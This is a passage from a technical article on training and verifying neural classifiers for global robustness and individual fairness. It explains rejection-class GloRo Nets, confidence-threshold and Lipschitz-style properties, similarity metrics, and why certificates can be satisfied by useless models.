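# Training classifiers for global robustness and individual fairness, and what such training can guarantee

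## Stating a property that a useful classifier can satisfy

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. Machine learning produces classifiers from examples, and people would like these classifiers to be globally robust and individually fair. A classifier is globally robust if no two nearly identical inputs receive conflicting classes, anywhere in the space of possible inputs. It is individually fair if any two people who count as similar receive similar treatment. Robustness matters where noise or an attacker can slightly change an input, as in malware detection or aircraft control, and fairness matters where the inputs describe people, as in lending, hiring and parole. Both properties concern pairs of inputs, including pairs nobody has observed, and they are mathematically similar enough that much the same training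 methods work for both.

Ordinary training delivers neither. A classifier has adjustable numbers, its weights θ, and training searches for the weights that minimise an average loss over m labelled examples:

minimise over θ: (1/m) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ))

Here L is a penalty that grows as the output f_θ(xᵢ) departs from the correct label yᵢ. A low average penalty over the examples does not limit the classifier's outputs for a pair of inputs outside them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, write the stronger goal as the same minimisation with the added condition that the trained classifier must satisfy a chosen property for all inputs.

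The most obvious property to put in the condition is satisfied only by classifiers that give every input the same answer. Researchers have therefore weakened it in several ways, and the resulting guarantees are not interchangeable.

### Classifiers, scores and verifiers

Most of the work concerns neural networks, which compute their output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The last layer holds one number per class, the scores z₁, …, zₙ, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

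softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest of these numbers is the confidence, conf(x). With two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, s = z₁ − z₂, and gives the first class the value 1/(1 + exp(−s)); the confidence is then never below 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie. On either side of it the predicted class differs, and close to it the confidence is low. (Confidence is only a number that the network computes. Nothing guarantees that answers with confidence 0.9 are right nine times in ten.)

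A verifier is a program that takes a fixed model and a property, then proves the property, returns a counterexample, or gives up. Testing is no substitute, because a test checks one input vector and leaves the rest of the admissible set unchecked (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). Two standards for verifiers are soundness and completeness, which *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) states for fairness. A sound verifier never certifies a biased model, and a complete verifier always finishes with either a certificate or a genuine violation.

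Fast verifiers usually give up completeness. They calculate with ranges that contain all the values a unit can take and some that it cannot, so they may report that a pair of inputs violates the property when it does not. These false alarms are easy to detect by running both inputs through the network and comparing the outputs, a check that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*.

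### From one input to all pairs

The property that verifiers most often handle is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at a given input x if every input within distance ε receives the same class:

for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x′) = class(x)

The distance ‖x − x′‖ is often the largest change in any single feature. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) name two drawbacks of local robustness in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. A result at one input does not carry over to unchecked inputs, and the appropriate ε varies between inputs, since an input deep inside a class should tolerate large changes while one near a boundary need tolerate hardly any. Chen and colleagues stress a further problem for security. Developers usually report the percentage of test inputs at which a model is locally robust, but that percentage is informative only if the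 inputs in use resemble the test set, and an attacker can choose inputs that do not.

Global robustness removes the reference point. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, give the general form:

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

This is local robustness at every input at once. Showing a violation takes two runs of the network, so computer scientists call it a 2-safety property. Most verifiers can check only properties of a single run. The product network, also known as self-composition, gets around this limit by placing two copies of the network, with the same weights, side by side. The verifier treats (x, x′) as one long input and (f(x), f(x′)) as one long output. The condition ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε then becomes an ordinary constraint on the input, and "the two classes differ" becomes one on the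 output. The verifier searches for an input that meets both. The two halves of any such input are a counterexample, and the property holds if the verifier proves that no such input exists. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks, already used this encoding.

Marabou, the tool that Athavale and colleagues build on, cannot express the output condition "the classes differ", so they run one query per class to check whether class i can have the highest score in one copy but not in the other. Using two copies doubles the number of ReLUs, and the verifier can simplify fewer of them because neither input is confined to a small neighbourhood. For these reasons, Katz and colleagues were limited in 2017 to networks of a few dozen nodes for global proofs, compared with several hundred for local ones.

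### Why the unrelaxed property forces a constant answer

The formula for global robustness can force a classifier to assign every input the same class, and no amount of computing power can fix this defect. Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1, and a classifier that satisfies the formula assigns class A to the input 0. Since 0 and 0.1 are within ε of each other, 0.1 also receives A. The same reasoning applies from 0.1 to 0.2, from 0.2 to 0.3, and so on up to 1. Every other number in the interval is within 0.1 of one of these eleven points, so it receives A as well.

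We can also use the argument in reverse to find counterexamples. If a classifier assigns A to 0 and B to 1, the class must change across at least one of the ten steps, and the two ends of that step are nearby inputs with different classes. We can find such a pair by evaluating the classifier at 0.5, keeping the half whose ends have different classes, and repeating. Four evaluations are enough.

A smaller ε only adds steps to the walk. With many features, the walk follows the straight line from x to x′ in N equal steps, where N is ‖x − x′‖/ε rounded up, so that no step exceeds ε. The input space need not be convex, as long as it is connected. The set of points reachable from x by steps of at most ε contains a small ball around each of its members, so it is open. Its complement is also open, because any point within ε of the set would belong to the set. A connected space cannot be split into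 two non-empty open sets, so the steps can reach every point.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the decision boundary, since any classifier with two classes has one and arbitrarily close inputs lie on opposite sides of it. The walk also shows that this conclusion can fail when the data has gaps. If one feature is a category, such as type of employment, and two different categories count as distance 1, then no step of length 0.1 leads from one category to another. A classifier can then satisfy the formula and still use two classes, provided that the class depends only on the categories. Earlier fairness verifiers relied on such a partition of the input space, which the 2024 paper criticises because a continuous feature then cannot change the class. For whole-number features, the result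 depends on ε. If age is measured in years and ε = 1, the walk can connect any two ages, so age alone cannot change the class. If ε = 0.5, no two different ages are close, so the formula does not restrict the effect of age.

### Four repairs

A satisfiable property has to interrupt the walk somewhere, and each repair does it by excusing certain pairs.

One repair adds an output, written ⊥, by which the classifier returns no class at all. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, then require only that two nearby inputs never receive two different real classes:

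‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ F(x) = F(x′) or F(x) = ⊥ or F(x′) = ⊥

This allows every pair in which at least one input receives ⊥. On the interval, a classifier could output A below 0.45, B above 0.55, and ⊥ in the band from 0.45 to 0.55. Inputs with different real classes are then more than 0.1 apart, and any sequence of inputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 must include one in the band. The band must cover the whole decision boundary, and a network can compute it from a limit on how fast its scores change.

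Another repair relies on confidence. It goes back to a property for detecting malicious software and websites, in which Chen and colleagues single out low-cost features, those an attacker can change at will. If the classifier rates a sample as malicious with probability at least, say, 0.98, then no change to the low-cost features may turn the verdict to benign. Below that level the cheap features may tip the balance, since they do carry information when nobody is cheating. Athavale and colleagues generalised the idea in 2024 to any classes and any notion of closeness:

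x and x′ close, and conf(x) > κ ⇒ class(x) = class(x′)

Two inputs are "close" if each feature i differs by at most its own tolerance εᵢ. The formula is the asymmetric version of the property. It has a condition only on the confidence of x, but it covers all ordered pairs, so either input can be x. It therefore constrains a close pair whenever at least one of the two confidences exceeds κ. The symmetric version, from the 2026 paper, adds the condition conf(x′) > κ, so it constrains a close pair only when both confidences exceed κ.

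Athavale and colleagues motivate the change with an example. A network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, but labels it "cat" with 60% confidence after a few pixels are altered. At a threshold of 80%, the asymmetric version counts this as a violation, while the symmetric version does not. They argue for the more lenient version because operators commonly discard answers below some confidence, and would discard this "cat". The argument is sound for such operators. In fact, the symmetric version is exactly the rejection-class property for a classifier that outputs ⊥ whenever its confidence is at or below κ. But a system that acts on every label regardless of confidence would act on the "cat", and the certificate gives no protection against that.

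A calculation on the interval shows how much the asymmetric and symmetric versions differ. Let the score difference be s(x) = a(x − 0.5), with class B where s is positive, and let κ = 0.75. The confidence exceeds 0.75 when s is larger than ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in absolute value, so every confident input lies more than 1.10/a from the boundary, and two confident inputs of opposite classes lie more than 2.20/a apart. For ε = 0.1, the asymmetric version therefore holds for slopes a up to about 11, and the symmetric one up to about 22. At a = 20, the input 0.56 receives B with confidence 0.77, while 0.49 receives A with confidence 0.55. These inputs are only 0.07 apart, so they violate the asymmetric version, but the symmetric version still holds. The 2026 paper uses an example of this kind to prove that the symmetric version does not imply the asymmetric one. The asymmetric version does imply the symmetric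 one, at the same threshold or any higher one. If the asymmetric version holds for ε/2 on a convex input space, the symmetric version holds for ε, because the midpoint between two confident inputs within ε of each other must share the class of both.

Using confidence complicates verification because softmax contains exponentials and the usual verifiers handle only piecewise linear functions. The 2024 method replaces softmax with an approximation whose error can reach (n − 2)/(√(n−1) + 1)² for n classes, plus a small fitting error. The main term is zero for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten, so the method suits classifiers with few classes.

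A different approach leaves labels aside and compares scores. Katz and colleagues proposed it for networks that control aircraft, and Fukuda and colleagues still use it in 2026. With ε for the distance between inputs and δ for the tolerance on the output, it reads:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ

Now each of the ten steps on the interval may change the score by δ, so with δ = 0.05 the score can climb from 0.25 at one end to 0.75 at the other, crossing a threshold of 0.5 on the way. This requirement is natural for a controller, whose output is itself the action (how hard to brake, for instance), because a small difference in braking does little harm. For a classifier, it allows the pairs that people complain about, such as two near-identical applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51, of whom only the second gets the loan. Such a conflict can arise only if both scores lie within δ of the threshold,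 so anyone whose score is further away is guaranteed the same decision as any near-identical applicant.

The last repair narrows the notion of closeness. Split the input into sensitive attributes x_s, such as sex or race, and the remaining features x_n, and compare only people who agree on all of x_n:

x_n = x′_n ⇒ class(x_s, x_n) = class(x′_s, x′_n)

John and colleagues obtain this property as a special case of a scheme with a separate tolerance for each group of features. In this case, the tolerance is unlimited for the sensitive attributes and zero for the others. The property does not constrain pairs that differ even slightly in any non-sensitive feature. A walk that can change only x_s stays among people with the same x_n, so the class may vary freely between people with different x_n. The property holds exactly when the decision does not depend on the sensitive attributes once the other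 features are given.

If x_n may also vary by ε, the same walk is possible again. The definition of global fairness that the 2024 paper takes from earlier verifiers allows this variation: people with different sensitive attributes, and other features within ε, must receive the same class. Each step of the walk can change income by ε and also switch the recorded sex, and if the walk ends with the wrong sex, one more step can switch sex alone. So if the non-sensitive features form a connected space, every classifier that satisfies the definition is constant. More generally, under any scheme of per-feature tolerances that demands equal labels, a continuous feature with a positive tolerance cannot influence the label. Fairness with a tolerance therefore needs a second repair, and Athavale and colleagues apply their confidence threshold to it. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*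 (2025) uses the same scheme for inputs encoded as bits, and treats robustness as the case of fairness in which the set of sensitive attributes is empty.

### Individual fairness and its metric

The idea of treating similar people similarly entered computer science with Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their complaint was about group fairness, which compares averages. A lender can approve equal shares of two groups and still be blatantly unfair to individuals, for example by deliberately picking the wrong members of one group. They consider a classifier M that assigns to each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and require for every two people x and y:

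D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is a similarity metric, a rule that gives the distance between two people with respect to the task, and D measures the distance between distributions. If the outcomes are yes and no, D can be the difference between the two people's probabilities of a yes. Two applicants at distance 0.1 may then differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of approval. This is a Lipschitz condition. It requires the classifier's Lipschitz constant, the largest change in its output per unit change in its input, to be at most 1.

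Randomness lets a classifier satisfy this definition despite the walk, because a probability can change in small steps, whereas a label has to jump. But the guarantee covers only the probabilities. Lecture slides from Duke University point out that the draw can still be arbitrarily unfair. For example, two identical applicants who each have a 50% chance may receive opposite decisions.

For a finite list of people, Dwork and colleagues find the best fair classifier with a linear program that has constraints for every pair. A neural network has infinitely many possible inputs, so its designers need a form that a verifier can check. John and colleagues supplied it with two thresholds, and Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, adopted it for networks whose output f is a class probability:

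for all x′, x″: d(x′, x″) ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ

This is the score tolerance from the previous section with a different distance measure. To certify a model, one computes δ_max, the largest difference in output over all pairs of people within ε of each other. The model is fair for every δ of at least δ_max. This condition is looser than the Lipschitz condition, because a single choice of ε and δ lets outputs differ by δ even when two people are nearly identical. A Lipschitz constant K sets the tolerance δ = Kε for every ε, which forces the outputs closer as two people become more alike. Benussi and colleagues therefore vary ε from 0.01 to 0.25 in their experiments and examine how the certified δ changes.

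What remains is d. The simplest family consists of the weighted metrics:

d(x′, x″) = (Σᵢ θᵢ |x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

Each weight θᵢ sets how much a difference in feature i counts. If sex has a weight of zero, two people who differ only in sex are at distance zero. The other features need a common scale. In a hiring example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) divides the difference in job experience by the largest difference in the data. If experience in the data spans twenty years, candidates with four and six years are 0.1 apart on that feature. Whoever sets θ must still decide how much a difference of 0.1 in experience should count relative to a difference of 0.1 in education.

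Zero weights on the sensitive attributes do not finish the job. Postcodes correlate with ethnicity, and a metric that requires everything except ethnicity to match will never compare residents of different districts; *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls this notion too permissive for that reason. One can lower the weight on postcode. Where the trace of the sensitive attribute lies in a combination of features, the Mahalanobis metric is more suitable:

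d(x′, x″) = √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″))

S is a matrix with a weight for each feature and a term for each pair of features, chosen so that the expression under the root is never negative. For example, if there are two features and S has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, two people who differ by Δ₁ in one feature and Δ₂ in the other are at distance |Δ₁ − Δ₂|. People who differ by one unit in the same direction on both features are at distance zero, while people who differ by one unit in only one feature are at distance 1. Such a matrix would make sense if one social group scored about a unit higher on both features for reasons that should not count. A neural network that maps people to points, with distance measured between the points, is more flexible still, but this distance is harder to interpret.

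The choice of which people to compare strongly affects whether a network counts as fair. Benussi and colleagues removed the sensitive features from four standard datasets, trained networks on the rest, and certified them under weighted and Mahalanobis metrics. For people 0.25 apart, the bound on the difference in output exceeded 0.5, which is enough for opposite decisions at the usual threshold. All of these networks would have been perfectly fair under the rule that compares only people with identical non-sensitive features.

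Choosing a metric is partly empirical, because data can show how features correlate with one another and with group membership, and which of them predict repayment. But whether a lender may act on a difference that predicts repayment is a moral question. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expect it to be at most society's best current approximation, and want it to be public and open to revision, whether a regulator imposes it or a civil rights organisation proposes it. They think machine learning can help with distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups may need human insight. In their affirmative action example, if unequal access to resources has left potential undeveloped, test scores understate it, and one may hold that the strongest members of the disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members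 of the other group, whatever their raw scores. Someone who rejects that premise will choose another metric. Both will say that they treat similar people similarly, and a training method will enforce whichever metric it is given.

Obtaining the metric from people also has limits. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that people who are similar in one context may not be similar in another, and that defining similarity is up to policymakers. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) discusses another proposal, which puts a human arbiter in charge of the metric. An expert panel could score only a small sample of pairs of individuals, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) states that no method based on a sample can guarantee fairness for all pairs. That seems unavoidable, because two people whom the panel never compared might be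 at distance zero, and the sample might not reveal it.

The Duke University slides mention that every classifier is fair under some metric. For example, the distance between two people can be defined as the difference in how the classifier treats them. A firm that writes its own metric after training can therefore certify the model it already has, which is a good reason for someone else to set the metric beforehand. Even a well-chosen metric does not guarantee that groups will be treated similarly. If the members of two groups are on average far apart under the metric, an individually fair classifier can treat the groups very differently.

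### Satisfying the property with a useless model

Even a useless classifier can satisfy each repaired version of the property. Leino and colleagues note that labelling every input ⊥ satisfies their definition, and Dwork and colleagues note that a constant mapping always satisfies the Lipschitz condition. A certificate therefore means little without a measure of how useful the classifier is.

| Form of the property | How to meet it emptily | Figure to report beside it |
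|---|---|---|
| Rejection class | Output ⊥ for every input | Verified-robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that receive the correct class and not ⊥ |
| Confidence threshold κ | Keep every confidence at or below κ | The share of test inputs with the correct class and a confidence above κ |
| Score tolerance δ, including ε-δ fairness | Output one score for everyone | Balanced accuracy, and the share of people whose score is more than δ from the threshold |
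| Only the sensitive attributes may differ | Delete the sensitive attributes | Accuracy, and the certified δ under a metric that takes proxies into account |

Requiring plain accuracy alongside the property is a weak safeguard against useless classifiers, and with a confidence threshold it can fail entirely. Dividing all of a network's scores by a large constant keeps the highest score highest, so the labels and accuracy don't change, but it lowers the confidences. On the interval, the classifier with slope a = 2 makes the same decisions as the one with slope 20, yet its confidence never rises above 0.73. At κ = 0.75 it satisfies both confidence versions for every ε, because they no longer apply to any input.

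The score tolerance has the same weakness, because a small δ can reflect nothing more than a narrow range of scores. Replacing f with 0.5 + 0.01(f − 0.5) divides δ_max by 100 but leaves every decision at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. Balanced accuracy, which Benussi and colleagues report, doesn't reveal this compression because it depends only on the decisions. It is the average of the shares of correct answers within each class, so it does reveal a constant classifier, which gets 0.5 on two classes however imbalanced the data. Compression can't improve the share of people whose score is more than δ_max from the threshold, because it shrinks δ_max and each score's distance from the threshold by the same factor.

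The results of Athavale and colleagues from 2024 show that this issue arises in practice. Their network for the Adult dataset, which predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, had an accuracy of 0.77, and they proved it robust for confidences above 0.5. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so this threshold excludes almost no inputs. After accounting for the error of the softmax approximation, the proof covers all inputs with confidence above about 0.51. The walk therefore applies nearly in full, and the label can change only from one category to another or across a stretch of inputs where the network gives both classes nearly equal confidence. But about 76% of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting the lower income would have scored 0.76. The proof is correct, but we would expect a network that hardly distinguishes between people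 to be this robust.

Their network for COMPAS, a dataset on defendants' risk of reoffending, is at the opposite extreme. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, the verifier found counterexamples at confidence thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, and proved the property only at 0.999. That guarantee applies to defendants for whom the network's confidence exceeds 0.999, so its usefulness depends on how many there are.

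## Adding a rejection class

A neural network can satisfy the rejection-class property if it computes one more number for each input. Leino and colleagues call such networks GloRo Nets. A GloRo Net scores the classes as usual, then uses a limit on how fast the scores can change to check whether a nearby input could receive a different class. If the limit rules this out, the network accepts the input and outputs its class. Otherwise, it rejects the input by outputting ⊥.

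### Computing the rejection score

Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i. Moving the input by a distance r then changes fᵢ by at most Kᵢr. Suppose class j has the highest score at x. Within distance ε of x, score j can fall by at most Kⱼε and a rival score i can rise by at most Kᵢε, so the rival can gain at most (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε on the leader. The rejection score is the highest value any rival would reach if it gained the full amount:

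f_⊥(x) = max over i ≠ j of [fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε]

The network appends f_⊥ to its scores and outputs the class with the highest one, where ⊥ now counts as a class.

For example, let two classes have scores 4.0 and 2.5, and let both constants be 1. At radius 0.5, the rejection score is 2.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 3.5, which is below 4.0, so the network accepts the input. At radius 0.8, the rejection score is 2.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.1, so the network rejects the same input. The decision changes at radius 0.75, where the most the second class can gain on the first equals the first's lead of 1.5.

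We can now prove that the original network is locally robust at every accepted input. Acceptance means that fⱼ(x) > f_⊥(x). For any x′ within ε of x and any rival i:

fᵢ(x′) ≤ fᵢ(x) + Kᵢε ≤ f_⊥(x) − Kⱼε < fⱼ(x) − Kⱼε ≤ fⱼ(x′)

The first and last inequalities are the Lipschitz bounds for scores i and j. The second holds because f_⊥(x) is at least fᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε, and the third is the acceptance condition. So class j still has the highest score at x′.

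A network that rejects at radius ε therefore cannot accept two inputs within ε of each other and give them different classes. Rejecting at radius ε/2 is enough to guarantee this. Suppose the network rejects at radius ε/2 and accepts x₁ as class a and x₂ as class b, where x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart. Their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both. The original network is locally robust at x₁ and x₂, so it must assign the midpoint both a and b. It gives each input only one class, so a = b. Equivalently, a network that rejects at radius ε is globally robust for pairs up to 2ε apart. The midpoint need not be a possible input. For example, the midpoint between two types of employment is not itself a type of employment, but the proof only requires that the network can compute scores there.

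The formula for f_⊥ is conservative because it assumes that a single direction of input movement lowers the leader's score and raises the rival's as fast as each can change. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version, which replaces Kᵢ + Kⱼ with a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the difference fⱼ − fᵢ. Suppose each score in the example is a coordinate of a vector that moves no further than the input does. The two constants are still 1, but the difference between two coordinates changes by at most √2 ≈ 1.41 per unit of input movement. At radius 0.8, the rejection score is then 3.63 instead of 4.1, so the network accepts the input instead of rejecting it.

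The same construction works for individual fairness under a Mahalanobis metric. Factoring the metric's matrix S as AᵀA makes the distance between two people, x and x′, the Euclidean distance between Ax and Ax′. A GloRo Net that takes Ax as input instead of x and rejects at radius ε/2 never gives different classes to two accepted people within ε of each other under that metric. If the metric gives sex no weight, A removes sex from the input.

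### Training with rejection as a wrong answer

Leino and colleagues train the network with the usual cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the softmax value of the correct class. No training example has ⊥ as its correct label, so they add a zero for ⊥ to each label. In the example with scores 4.0 and 2.5, suppose the leading class is correct. Without a rejection score, p is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. With the rejection score for radius 0.5, p falls to 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.60. At radius 0.8, the loss is 0.85. Training can lower this loss by widening the lead of the correct class or by reducing the constants Kᵢ, so the loss penalises steepness in the network that doesn't help to separate the classes.

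Dividing all scores by a constant doesn't change which inputs the network assigns to ⊥, because it shrinks the leads and the constants Kᵢ by the same factor. With a confidence threshold, such rescaling can change which inputs the network rejects.

Leino and colleagues get better results with a loss modelled on TRADES, an earlier method that weighs correct answers against stable ones:

L_T(x, y) = L_CE(f(x), y) + λ · D_KL(f̄(x) ‖ f(x))

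Here L_CE is the cross-entropy of the original network f, and f̄ is the network with the rejection score. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The first term rewards the correct label and does not depend on ⊥. The second grows as ⊥ takes probability away from the classes, whichever label is correct. The weight λ balances the two terms, and for one network that recognises handwritten digits it rose from 0.1 to 2.0 during training. The original TRADES estimates instability by attacking the network and so can miss the worst nearby input, whereas f_⊥ accounts for the worst case and often overestimates it. Training at a slightly larger radius than the one to be certified also helped, such as 1.74 for a target of 1.58.

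### Bounding the Lipschitz constant

The method needs the constants Kᵢ, and computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is impractical. Leino and colleagues multiply bounds for the separate layers. A layer first multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Adding a constant changes no distances, and ReLU never increases them, so for a network with k layers:

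K ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_k‖

This product can be far too large, because a layer may shrink the direction that the previous layer stretches most. Suppose one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Together the two layers leave positive inputs unchanged, so the true constant there is 1, but the product of the norms is 9. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is about 3.5 billion.

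Training against the product reduces this looseness, because the loss contains the bound. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the bound for the GloRo Net was 15.8, several orders of magnitude below that of a conventionally trained network. Leino and colleagues searched for pairs of inputs whose scores differed sharply, and showed that the true constant was at least 11.0, or 70% of the bound. This percentage was 83% for handwritten digits, but only 47% for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. If the true constant on CIFAR-10 were 11.0 and the network could use it instead of the bound, the share of test images both classified correctly and accepted would rise from 58% to about 64%.

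Leino and colleagues prove that if a classifier labels a finite set of points and certifies them all at radius ε with local Lipschitz constants, then another classifier exists that gives the points the same labels and certifies them all at radius ε with a single global constant. Some researchers had doubted that one constant for the whole input space could work at all, because a network may be steep in regions where no data lies, and the global constant then penalises inputs in flat regions as well. A local constant covers only the neighbourhood of one input, which avoids this problem but requires a new calculation for every input.

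Their proof constructs this classifier for two classes. By the midpoint argument, certified points with different labels are more than 2ε apart. The classifier gives every input the label of the nearest point in the set, so each point in the set is more than ε from the boundary between the labels. The score g(x) is the distance from x to that boundary divided by ε, positive on one side and negative on the other. Distance to a boundary changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so the Lipschitz constant of g is at most 1/ε. At every point in the set |g| exceeds 1, which is the lead needed for a certificate at radius ε.

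The theorem removes an objection in principle, but it does not show that training will find such a classifier, or that the product of norms will be close to the true constant of the network that training finds. It also implies nothing about accuracy on new inputs, because the construction starts from labeled points and copies the label of the nearest one.

### Verified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

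The usual measure is verified-robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that receive the correct class and not ⊥. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues reached 62.8% at radius 1.58 in 2021. With pixel values from 0 to 1, this radius allows an attacker to turn at most two pixels from black to white. The best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee in their comparison, BCOP from 2019, had reached 56.7%. Without the rejection class, Leino and colleagues' network classified 97.0% of the test images correctly, so it rejected about a third of the images despite having the right answer. Their attacks left 81.9% of the images correctly classified. The true share that is both correct and robust therefore lies between 62.8% and 81.9%, and some of the rejections may be due to a loose bound.

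On CIFAR-10 the result was 58.4% at radius 36/255 (about 0.14), slightly below BCOP's earlier 58.7%. This radius is so small that a perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, changes each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

Randomized smoothing did better on CIFAR-10, with 64.2%. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, and its certificates hold only with high probability. It took more than ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, while the GloRo Net took under half a second. These two approaches still lead for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

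Most of the later progress in Lipschitz-based training has come from orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. If no layer stretches or shrinks anything, one layer can't undo the stretching of another, and the looseness in the example with the factors of three disappears. Every spectral norm is 1, and so is the product. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal or otherwise limit their norms to 1:

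- A penalty in the loss, such as ‖WᵀW − I‖², pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. It competes with the classification loss, so the matrices come close to orthogonality without necessarily reaching it.
- A formula can convert unrestricted parameters into a suitable matrix. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), the matrix exponential. For 2 × 2 matrices it always yields a rotation, whatever numbers θ contains, and rotations preserve length.
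- The optimiser can move directly along the set of orthogonal matrices, so that each update starts and ends in the set.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take the last of these routes in *LipNeXt*. To save time, they approximate the matrix exponential in each update by its first few terms, and they reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data. This allowed them to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They compare LipNeXt with BRONet (Lai et al., 2025). The table adds the GloRo results from 2021.

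| Test | GloRo Net (2021) | BRONet (2025) | LipNeXt (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 36/255 | 58.4% | 70.6% | 73.2% |
| The same, trained with extra synthetic images | – | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, radius 36/255 | 22.4% | 29.0% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), radius 36/255 | – | 37.6% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, radius 1 | – | – | 22.4% |

Verified accuracy still falls quickly as the radius grows. The LipNeXt model that reaches 81.7% on CIFAR-10 drops to 55.8% at three times the radius. Some networks have lower accuracy on unaltered images in exchange for higher verified accuracy at larger radii. Among networks trained without synthetic images, the highest verified accuracy at 108/255 in the comparison by Hu and colleagues is 49.0%, from a 2022 network. That network classifies only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.0% for the larger LipNeXt model.

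Lipschitz methods do not yet suit every architecture. Transformers rely on attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another and so have no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt has no attention layers and instead moves information across an image by shifting part of the data by one position.

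### What holds for every choice of weights

A GloRo Net that rejects at radius ε/2 gives the same class to any two inputs it accepts that are within ε of each other. This holds for any weights, including the random ones before training, as long as the Kᵢ are true upper bounds for those weights. During training, Leino and colleagues use quick estimates of the norms that may be slightly too low. The guarantee still holds for the finished network if one computes proper bounds for its final weights.

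Brau and colleagues point out that a network can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and still be useless, because its design does not make the leads large and training has to. If the leads are small, the certificates hold only for radii close to zero, and the network rejects nearly every input at any practical radius. Brau and colleagues also stress that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

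Accepted answers can still be wrong quite often, because an input can lie far from any decision boundary and be on the wrong side of it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applied GloRo training to HIGGS, a physics dataset with two classes and 28 features, and tested the network on 500,000 examples. The network classified 71.9% of them correctly. It could certify 82.9%, but only 62.7% were both certified and correct. Rejecting the uncertified 17% would therefore reduce the error rate among the remaining answers only from 28% to 24%. On a CIFAR-10 network, rejecting 54% of the images would reduce it from 42% to 22%.

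The guarantee against conflicts also holds when the data changes, because it covers the whole input space. Accuracy and the rejection rate are measured on a test set and can change a great deal with the data. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) warn in *Beyond Robustness* that a classifier with 70% robust accuracy on one test set might have only 40% on another from the same distribution, if more of the second set's points fall near the boundaries. ⊥ does not reliably flag unfamiliar inputs either. A ReLU network is linear along any straight line once the line is far enough from the origin, so one class's lead over the others usually keeps growing there. The network may therefore accept an input that resembles nothing in its training data.

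Someone also has to decide what happens after a rejection. If a bank treats ⊥ as a refusal, the complete system has only two outcomes, approval and refusal, and the walk from the previous section applies again. On a connected input space, some pair of nearly identical applicants must then receive opposite decisions, even though the network never produces a conflict. Sending rejected applicants to a loan officer avoids an automatic refusal, but the guarantee does not cover the officer's decisions, so one applicant may get a loan immediately while a near-identical applicant waits and is then turned down.

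### Errors in the certifier code

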